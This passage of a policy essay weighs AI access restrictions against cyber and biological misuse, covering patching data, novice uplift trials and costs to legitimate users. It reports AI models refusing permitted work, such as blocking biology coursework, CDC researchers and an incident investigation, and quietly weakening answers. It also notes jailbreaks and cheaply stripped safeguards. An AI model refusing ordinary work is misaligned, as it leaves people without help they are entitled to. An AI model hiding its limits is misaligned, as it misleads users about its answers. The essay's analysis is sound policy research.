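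Monitoring can also detect misuse too late to prevent all the harm. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts and warned affected organisations. By then the hackers had broken into some of their targets. In the Boko Haram case, academics made the misuse public, and it isn't clear how much the companies had already noticed.

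Better monitoring may also lead attackers to switch to downloaded models, where the developer can't see them. But as long as open models are less capable, attackers who switch will get less help.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concluded from this kind of progress that the dispute over who should have Mythos no longer mattered. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier to other countries without curbing attacks. The measured lag doesn't fully support the claim that the frontier has moved. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, but those models still trail the restricted ones. Uren's argument is strong if a restriction is meant to keep a capability from attackers permanently, but much weaker if it is meant to gain time.

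In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for gaining time. She observes that the best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A capability that needs a huge computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. To keep it from everyone dangerous, a government would have to supervise more and more people, with less and less success.

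Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing may mean using the restricted model for defence, but it also includes measures without AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. Bernardi and colleagues recommended similar measures to reduce harm without controlling access.

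Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and she supports limited restrictions for this purpose. Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. She admits these may not be enough, because a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once.

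How much protection the buffer provides depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they know about a fixed set of software flaws on the first day and repair half of the remaining flaws every *h* months. After *t* months, the share still unrepaired is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). The table uses AISI's range of four to seven months for the delay.

| Time to repair half the flaws | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
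|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

With slow repairs, three extra months of delay reduce the share of flaws left unrepaired from 79% to 67%. Defenders working at the faster rate would reduce it to 25% in only four months. In this example, repairing flaws faster reduces the share far more than extending the restriction does.

The faster rate is realistic for some organisations. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). But companies can't install a patch until somebody has written it, and people keep finding new flaws. An attacker may need only one flaw, and the best result in the table would still leave about 900 out of an initial 10,000.

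### Did Project Glasswing use the time?

Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the clearest test so far of the adaptation buffer. If open models trail Mythos Preview by four to seven months, they would match it between August and November.

Defenders found flaws very quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds by July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only 33 organisations supplied data.

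Repairs were much slower, at least in the published records:

| Date in 2026 | Group of flaws | Number | Recorded patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported | 530 | 75 |
| 22 May | All open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported | 1,596 | 97 |
| 6 October | Flaws that partners and Anthropic had verified | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 |
| 2 November | All findings in Anthropic's open-source ledger, many unverified | 37,966 | 217 |

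The October patch count comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which doesn't specify which flaws the patches fixed. If each patch fixed one flaw and defenders started with the serious ones, they had fixed about 28% of the serious flaws. If they fixed flaws regardless of severity, the share of serious flaws fixed would be closer to 7%.

The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, reports that less than 1% of the findings have a recorded fix and calls the result a "staggering failure". Comparing fixes with all findings is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet verified many of them or told anyone who could repair them.

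A fairer measure counts only the flaws that software maintainers had known about for some time. Anthropic had reported 1,596 by 22 May, according to a copy of its dashboard text posted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. Even if all 217 fixes recorded by November were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 14% of them after more than five months. At the slow rate in the example above, they would have fixed about 27%.

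The ledger misses some fixes. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. If all 442 were repaired and belonged to the May group, the share fixed would rise to 28%. On either count, open-source repairs have proceeded at roughly the slow rate or below it.

Anthropic gave several reasons in May for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to the work of overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to report flaws more slowly. The 90-day period for those first reports ended by 20 August, so it can't explain why the ledger showed only 120 more fixes by November.

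Checking the reports takes time too. Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of the findings it has assessed are real. Yet the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws and confirmed only six, all of low severity, though one project may not be typical. The security expert Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of the early figures and objected that Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk, which is sensible but makes its claims hard to check.

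Organisations that controlled their own software did better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a less capable public model through Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. It has since offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help those projects, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. Credits for using AI won't necessarily provide the staff to review repairs, though.

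### When a repair reveals the flaw

A patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model produced working attacks for eight of the flaws. It did the same for eight of 21 Windows patches, all within 18 hours. Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of the computers an organisation manages, according to SecurityWeek.

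By late October an open-weight model could do something similar. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, for roughly $1,000 each. So for this skill, the extra time Glasswing provided had largely run out within seven months. Users who had installed Mozilla's fixes were safe from these attacks, but a project with a long queue of unpublished fixes will now have to release them to users quickly.

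Adapting to biological risks may take longer than patching software. Toner suggests DNA synthesis screening as one measure, and in 2025 she believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The US screening policy of November 2026 takes 340 days to come fully into force, longer than the seven months at the top of AISI's range for cyber.

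## How much harm does restricting a model prevent?

Restricting an AI model can prevent only the harm that the model would add beyond what people could already do without it. If a public library holds the same instructions, a chatbot's refusal to repeat them prevents no harm. Researchers call this added harm *marginal risk*. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a test in the dispute over open weights. They noted that language models can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that such information is also on the internet.

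Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown what open models added to it.

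How much harm a restriction prevents depends on the type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because adapting a free image model to a particular victim takes less skill than using Photoshop. They judged it low for finding flaws in software. Attackers had used automated tools for that for years, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that any attacker had succeeded in using an open model for it.

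### What would people use instead?

A rough formula shows what the estimate depends on. Suppose *N* people attempt an attack, a restriction keeps a share *s* of them away from the model, and each successful attack does damage *D*. Let *p*₁ be the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance with the best alternative. The harm prevented is then:

*N* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D*

If 100 people attempt an attack, and the restriction stops 80 of them from using a model that would have raised their chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, it prevents about a third of one attack on average. That benefit is small if the attack is a minor fraud and very large if it is a pandemic. The restriction prevents less harm when jailbreaks and stolen accounts let more people use the model, or when capable open-weight models raise the chance of success without it.

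Much of the disagreement is about *p*₀. A served model may add a lot compared with a search engine but very little compared with a model anyone can download. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biology, reports that her team found the open-weight models it tested "quite comparable" to the most advanced models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If that holds generally, blocking biology questions on a served model mainly stops people who can't run a downloaded one or don't think to. The research on guns offers limited comfort, because the people least likely to switch weapons are those in a quarrel or a short crisis, whereas making a pathogen takes planning.

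*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to model releases. It treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats what is already available at low cost, and reserves the most extensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

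Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of a successful attack by 10%, every developer can truthfully describe its own addition as small, even though the chance has grown to about 2.6 times its original level. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal the increase.

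### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the other resources available. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

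The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial roughly measured how much an unrestricted model helps people who already have the internet, which is what matters for access controls.

Access to models did not measurably improve the main result. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

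Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with AI models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modestly lower chance of success, no effect, and a more than doubled chance.

Small gains at each step could compound over a whole project. If three steps were independent and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, perhaps because the same few able people tended to succeed at all of them.

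The trial was also too small for such a difficult project. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, but fairly good evidence against the very large effect many people feared.

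Specialists had expected more people with models to finish. The median forecast was 27%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Biosecurity and virology experts predicted less accurately than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, that chance would only double. This seems sensible, since a person who can do the laboratory work still needs a motive, materials and a way to cause harm.

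The trial may have made the task easier than a real attack in some ways and the models less useful in others. It supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one working project. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for advice. A researcher who helped run the trial notes in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that people may get better at using models with practice. The researcher doesn't claim to know which bias is larger.

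### Uplift at a computer

AI models help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that range is about the same as the top of the range in the laboratory trial.

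The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models by themselves 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with models thus scored about half as high as the latest models alone. Safeguards were not the main obstacle, since 89.6% of Zhang's participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite them. In the formula, *s* was low.

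### How much does hands-on skill protect us?

The usual explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory results is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. A recipe can't teach a cook exactly how dough should feel. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose anthrax attack in Tokyo failed, is a standard example. The head of its biological work had studied virology, but the group still struggled to produce and spread its biological agents. Its nerve gas, by contrast, killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

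But Aum also used the wrong strain, and a well-informed adviser might have pointed this out. This part of the failure looks less like a lack of skill than a lack of knowledge, which an AI model can supply.

Something similar may have happened in the 2025 trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviews the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It looks at a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and join them correctly.

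| Participants with AI models | Original count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | Not separated | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |

Of the 56 people with the right materials, 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. The original count included all 56, so the success rate was 21% and most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

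If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have made the correct DNA. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. The new count suggests that lack of hands-on skill explains less of the failure than the first results implied, but it doesn't show how much success in the whole project would have risen with better advice.

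Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, separate routine technique, which people can learn in days to months, from the judgement needed to solve an unfamiliar problem, which takes years. They argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on the difficulty of routine technique. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard. But only five of its 76 members completed all the core tasks in eight weeks.

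Many people already have the routine skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, by a government estimate that Jia and colleagues cite. A model might give a trained biologist specialised judgement, which a trial of novices can't measure. According to the METR essay, trials with teams of experts are needed but would probably be much harder to run, partly because researchers have no agreed way to score success at something new.

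The limited evidence on real attempts also points to people beyond the novice stage. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Its author, who works on AI and bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people do some design work that used to need experts, but can't replace laboratory supplies.

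### What has changed since 2025?

The trial's participants mostly used models that developers have since replaced, and they had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give practical support on others. This is the developer's own assessment, but Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they coped better with badly written questions.

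Other sources are more cautious. Guerra told Axios that August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces 100 new tasks because tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting results of ordinary lab work. High scores on the older tests may therefore overstate how useful a model is in the lab.

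Novices would probably get more help from 2026 models than the trial found, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with those models. The METR essay recommends a new trial about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running.

The essay also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because building them takes months. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a served model, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Underestimating the risk is therefore more harmful for open-weight models.

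### Why cyber is different

Unlike making a pathogen, a cyberattack requires no laboratory work such as growing cells, and no orders that a supplier would see. A model that writes working attack code has already made the weapon. If it runs as an *agent*, a program that carries out a series of actions by itself, it can also use the weapon. It can test the code on a copy of the target, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a step has failed.

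The user's skill therefore matters less, and a model's test results are a better guide to uplift than in biology. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, so once GLM-5.2 was available, restricting the older model would have prevented little harm. Restricting a much stronger model, such as Mythos Preview, could still prevent a good deal of harm.

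Such tests may still overstate the danger, because a real attacker has to find a way into the network, avoid its defenders and turn the intrusion into money or secrets. But a model can keep trying many targets at little extra cost.

The 2024 judgement that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding flaws depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers. Project Glasswing was an attempt to maintain that advantage with the most capable models. Attackers have since used Claude for espionage and used open-source agents to attack Taiwan's government, but nobody knows how many of those intrusions would have succeeded with older tools.

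The added risk also differs between skills. If Z.ai's own test figures are right, an attacker who can run the open-weight GLM-5.3 would be almost as good at finding flaws without Mythos 5 as with it, but considerably worse at exploiting them. The benefit of restricting Mythos 5 would shrink as open models caught up.

In the formula, cyber risk comes largely from *N*, because criminals attack constantly and even a slightly higher success rate produces many more victims. Biological risk comes largely from *D*, because few people try but one success could kill millions. A government could therefore reasonably restrict help with biological attacks on weaker evidence of uplift than it would require to restrict help with hacking.

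### What still works when model access leaks

Guerra says in her RAND interview that getting information out of a model is only "one small step" towards a biological attack. An attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy, led by Guerra, that sets out nine measures along this path. The strategy concentrates on attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a RAND (2026) podcast. The table groups the nine measures and shows what would happen to each group if an attacker had an unrestricted model on a private computer.

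| Line of defence | RAND's measures | After such a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Three, including safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive tools | Largely fails for that attacker |
| Access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Still works, unless the model helps the attacker get past it |
| Detection | Two: monitoring of model use, and sharing of warning signs | Developers can't see private use, but suppliers can still report suspicious orders |
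| Deterrence and response | Three: early warning, tracing of attacks to their source, and rapid response to outbreaks | Still works |

Screening DNA orders is the most useful backstop against an individual with few resources, who can download a model but still needs a DNA supplier.

Detection could improve if companies shared what they know. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary of the strategy, describes somebody who tries several AI models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys supplies from separate vendors. Each contact may look innocent. Only someone who saw them together would have reason to worry, and no single company can see them all.

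A state weapons programme can probably get round all of these barriers. RAND therefore relies on deterring such attackers by making an attack costlier or raising the odds of getting caught. But tracing an attack is slow. The FBI took almost seven years to build a case over the 2001 anthrax letters. The threat of exposure also does little to deter someone who expects to die.

Rapid response doesn't depend on identifying anyone. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the wider approach "deterrence by resilience", making would-be attackers less confident that an attack will succeed, spread or gain them anything. Faster vaccines and better surveillance would also save lives in a natural outbreak, so they are worth having even if nobody attempts an attack.

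The layers can fail together. If access controls, screening and detection each stop half of the attempts that reach them, one attempt in eight gets past all three. If the model leaks and access controls stop nothing, one in four gets through. If the leaked model also helps attackers evade screening, so that screening stops only a quarter of attempts, three in eight get through. The RAND podcast treats this help in bypassing controls as a separate risk from help with making a weapon.

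AI agents could also weaken controls on specialised biological tools. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding a tool's weights will be less effective at limiting access to it, and someone with a leaked general model could use it to rebuild specialised tools.

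RAND warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build and that several would be much less effective if the United States acted alone. Cyber defenders can also detect and respond to attacks, for example by watching networks for intruders and keeping backups. But they have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker with a capable, leaked hacking model may not need to order anything.

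## What do restrictions cost legitimate users?

Some people who mean no harm face delays, fees or refusals under access controls. Researchers have measured these effects best for select agents. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the two laws, which introduced compulsory registration and FBI checks. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent, as a control. They excluded papers the laws would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the number of remaining papers with the research funding recorded in two databases.

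| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the control bacterium also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Relative to the control, the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

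Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, notes that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive whatever the registration rules. Morse helped design the first version of the rules and worked for CDC, which enforces them, but the objection is sound. Funding for anthrax and Ebola research also rose sharply after the 2001 attacks. Some of the new money may have gone to start-up costs or to products such as vaccines, which wouldn't appear in a count of papers. The control can't correct for this unless funding for *Klebsiella* research had a similar increase.

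The field grew despite the laws. Researchers published more papers each year after 2002, and more institutions took part. New scientists joined, but many soon left. International collaboration grew for Ebola but declined for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules on possession should have mattered least.

Interviews suggest how the rules could have raised costs. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said she waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter a top-security laboratory. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to begin training in a laboratory one security level lower. The Army adds its own requirements, so federal law doesn't account for all of that delay. Other researchers described spending grant money on guards and cameras, and having to record the exact volume of a sample when they moved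 it between containers in the same room.

In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) report hearing of institutions that had stopped supporting select agent research because of the expense and administrative work, and of others that had cut staff access and visits by outside scientists. They consulted too few people to estimate how common this was. Losing select agent researchers also harms security, because a country needs them to identify the agent and develop treatments after an attack.

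Few of the scientists want to abolish the controls. In a survey Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. They complained mainly about time, money and paperwork, and the government could reduce some of these burdens without weakening the FBI check.

### Gun permits and the right to bear arms

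Getting a gun permit burdens each applicant less than select agent registration burdens a laboratory, but many more people need a permit. Maryland, for example, requires most handgun buyers to take a four-hour safety course, give fingerprints and wait up to 30 days for a licence. Fees, travel and time off work are harder for poorer applicants to manage.

Delay can also leave someone without a gun when they need one for protection. In 2015 Carol Bowne, a New Jersey woman with a restraining order against a former partner, applied for a permit to buy a handgun. The police had 30 days to decide, but she was still waiting after about six weeks, when the man stabbed her to death outside her home. Nobody can know whether a gun would have saved her. Studies of permit laws count total deaths, which include any victims of this kind. The best of these studies still found fewer gun homicides with permits,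 though that average benefit does not help the people whom the delay harms.

Opponents also object to giving officials discretion. When North Carolina repealed its handgun permit law in 2023, supporters of the repeal argued that the law dated from the era of racial segregation and had let sheriffs turn away Black applicants.

In the United States, a gun buyer can challenge these burdens as violations of a constitutional right. The Supreme Court ruled in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) that New York could not require people to show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. The Court indicated that states could still require permits issued under objective criteria, but that long waits or very high fees might make those requirements unconstitutional too. A federal appeals court upheld Maryland's licence in 2024. The constitutional objection is therefore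 stronger against rules that let officials refuse a qualified applicant than against a prompt and affordable check.

### Scientists and security workers refused by AI models

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. Anthropic knew that the many false positives would frustrate legitimate users, but it accepted them because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

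The block affected people with no connection to dangerous research. An anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that the block covered questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier to allow more of these questions and more clinical work. In its own tests, the change cut diversions of biology questions to the weaker model by about 85%. That figure doesn't show how many harmless questions the classifier still blocks.

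The update did little to help professional scientists, whose questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Medical research often requires work with dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom.

Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered CDC researchers working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia elmondja, hogyan kell biológiai fegyvert csinálni?* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*. The report doesn't say whether this slowed the response to the outbreak. But a safeguard that stops CDC staff does a poor job of identifying dangerous users, since CDC decides which American laboratories may hold Ebola.

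At the launch of Fable 5, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the model might refuse some legitimate cybersecurity work. The following month, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack on the company. The refusals delayed a defender but didn't keep the capability from anyone, because open models could do the work.

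Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, at first without telling users. It later apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and decided to make the limits visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A hidden limit can do more damage than an open refusal, because a researcher may mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can do.

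The scientists Anthropic blocked over possible weapons research lost access entirely. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads. Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It blocked them because they combined sensitive work with attempts to hide their location and purpose. This was a reasonable precaution, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it at all, so a hidden location is weak evidence of bad intent.

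### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell propose a formula for deciding whether such costs are worth paying. They calculate the Misuse-Use Tradeoff by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The *Value Ratio* compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

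The *Targetedness Ratio* compares how much the restriction affects each:

Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses flagged ÷ % of uses flagged) × (average effect on a flagged misuse ÷ average effect on a flagged use)

If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys. One sentence in the paper defines targetedness as use over misuse, the inverse of the ratio in its equation, but only the equation's version gives a better-targeted restriction a higher score.

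Suppose a million people each use a model once, and ten of them are malicious. A check blocks 95% of the malicious users and 1% of the rest. On average, it will block about 10,000 legitimate users and 9.5 malicious ones, or roughly 1,050 legitimate users for each malicious one.

If one misuse does a thousand times as much harm as one use does good, the Value Ratio is about 0.01 and the Targetedness Ratio is 95. Their product is 0.95, so the check does slightly more harm than good. It prevents 9,500 units of harm but destroys 10,000 units of benefit. If one misuse instead does a million times as much harm, the product is about 950, and the check is clearly worthwhile even though it still makes 10,000 mistakes.

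The next table adds a better classifier, which flags 85% fewer legitimate users and still catches 95% of the malicious ones.

| Harm of one misuse ÷ benefit of one use | Product if 1% of legitimate users are flagged | Product if 0.15% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 950 | 6,300 |

Reducing false positives by 85% makes the product almost seven times as large, enough to justify the check in the first row. But a pandemic can be a thousand or more times as severe as a petty fraud, and few improvements to a classifier could make that much difference. Whether a check is justified therefore depends mainly on how severe the misuse would be. A check that makes sense for questions about enhancing viruses could be indefensible for questions about writing marketing emails, even if it is equally accurate for both.

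Severity is also the hardest number to estimate, because most attempted misuses would fail. Suppose a successful biological attack would do a billion times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. If access to the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one in a thousand, the average misuse does a million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. If it raises that chance by only one in a million, the average misuse does a thousand times as much, and the check is no longer worthwhile. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the anonymous biologist is about how large that increase is. Anthropic reports that its assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, while the biologist argues that the company has published little evidence of its competence in biology.

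The example also assumes that a flag affects legitimate and malicious users equally. Sending a flagged question to a weaker model instead of refusing it improves the ratio if a student still gets most of what they need and an attacker doesn't. The ratio worsens if attackers switch to an open-weight model while law-abiding users, whose employers may forbid that, go without. A gun permit requirement burdens legitimate users differently, because it delays every lawful buyer a little and refuses only a few.

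It may also be optimistic to assume that a check would catch 95% of malicious users while flagging only 1% of the rest. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI program for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so it flagged AI text only about three times as often as human text. Detecting intent from a single question could be harder still. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour over many requests, which should give a better ratio but requires more monitoring.

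They also count effects on people other than the user. Restricting academics' access to advanced models, for example, makes it harder for society to find flaws in those models. Preventing misuse can also have wider benefits. They cite one study's estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not filter email, which would make email far less useful to everyone.

### Why it is easier to vet a small group

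Most of the million users in the example will never need help with a dangerous virus, so a developer can block that help by default and vet only the people who ask for it. Suppose 5,000 people apply and five of them are malicious. Even if the vetting is no more accurate than the original check, it will stop almost all of the five malicious applicants and wrongly refuse about 50 legitimate ones. There will be about ten wrongful refusals for each malicious applicant stopped, compared with 1,050 under the original check.

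The improvement depends on the assumption that malicious users make up a larger share of applicants than of all users, which is plausible because they want the restricted capability. If their share were the same in both groups, the number of wrongful refusals per malicious applicant stopped would not change.

Better checks are also more practical for a small group. Spending an hour on each of the 5,000 applicants would take one person about two and a half years of working time, compared with 500 years for a million users. In that hour, a reviewer can call the applicant's employer or ask about an unclear answer. Offering appeals to 50 rejected applicants is also realistic. The select agent programme has the same advantage, since it gives fewer than 9,000 people access.

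This saving depends on the default block being precise. If the classifier also stops ordinary health questions, doctors, nurses and students also need vetted access, and the pool is no longer small. The calculation also leaves out legitimate scientists who never apply because the form is too long or they expect a refusal.

### Who gets the best tools?

Deciding who gets access also gives AI companies power over their customers' competitors. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in cybersecurity because security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. A firm with access may find flaws that its rivals can't and win customers from them. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview.

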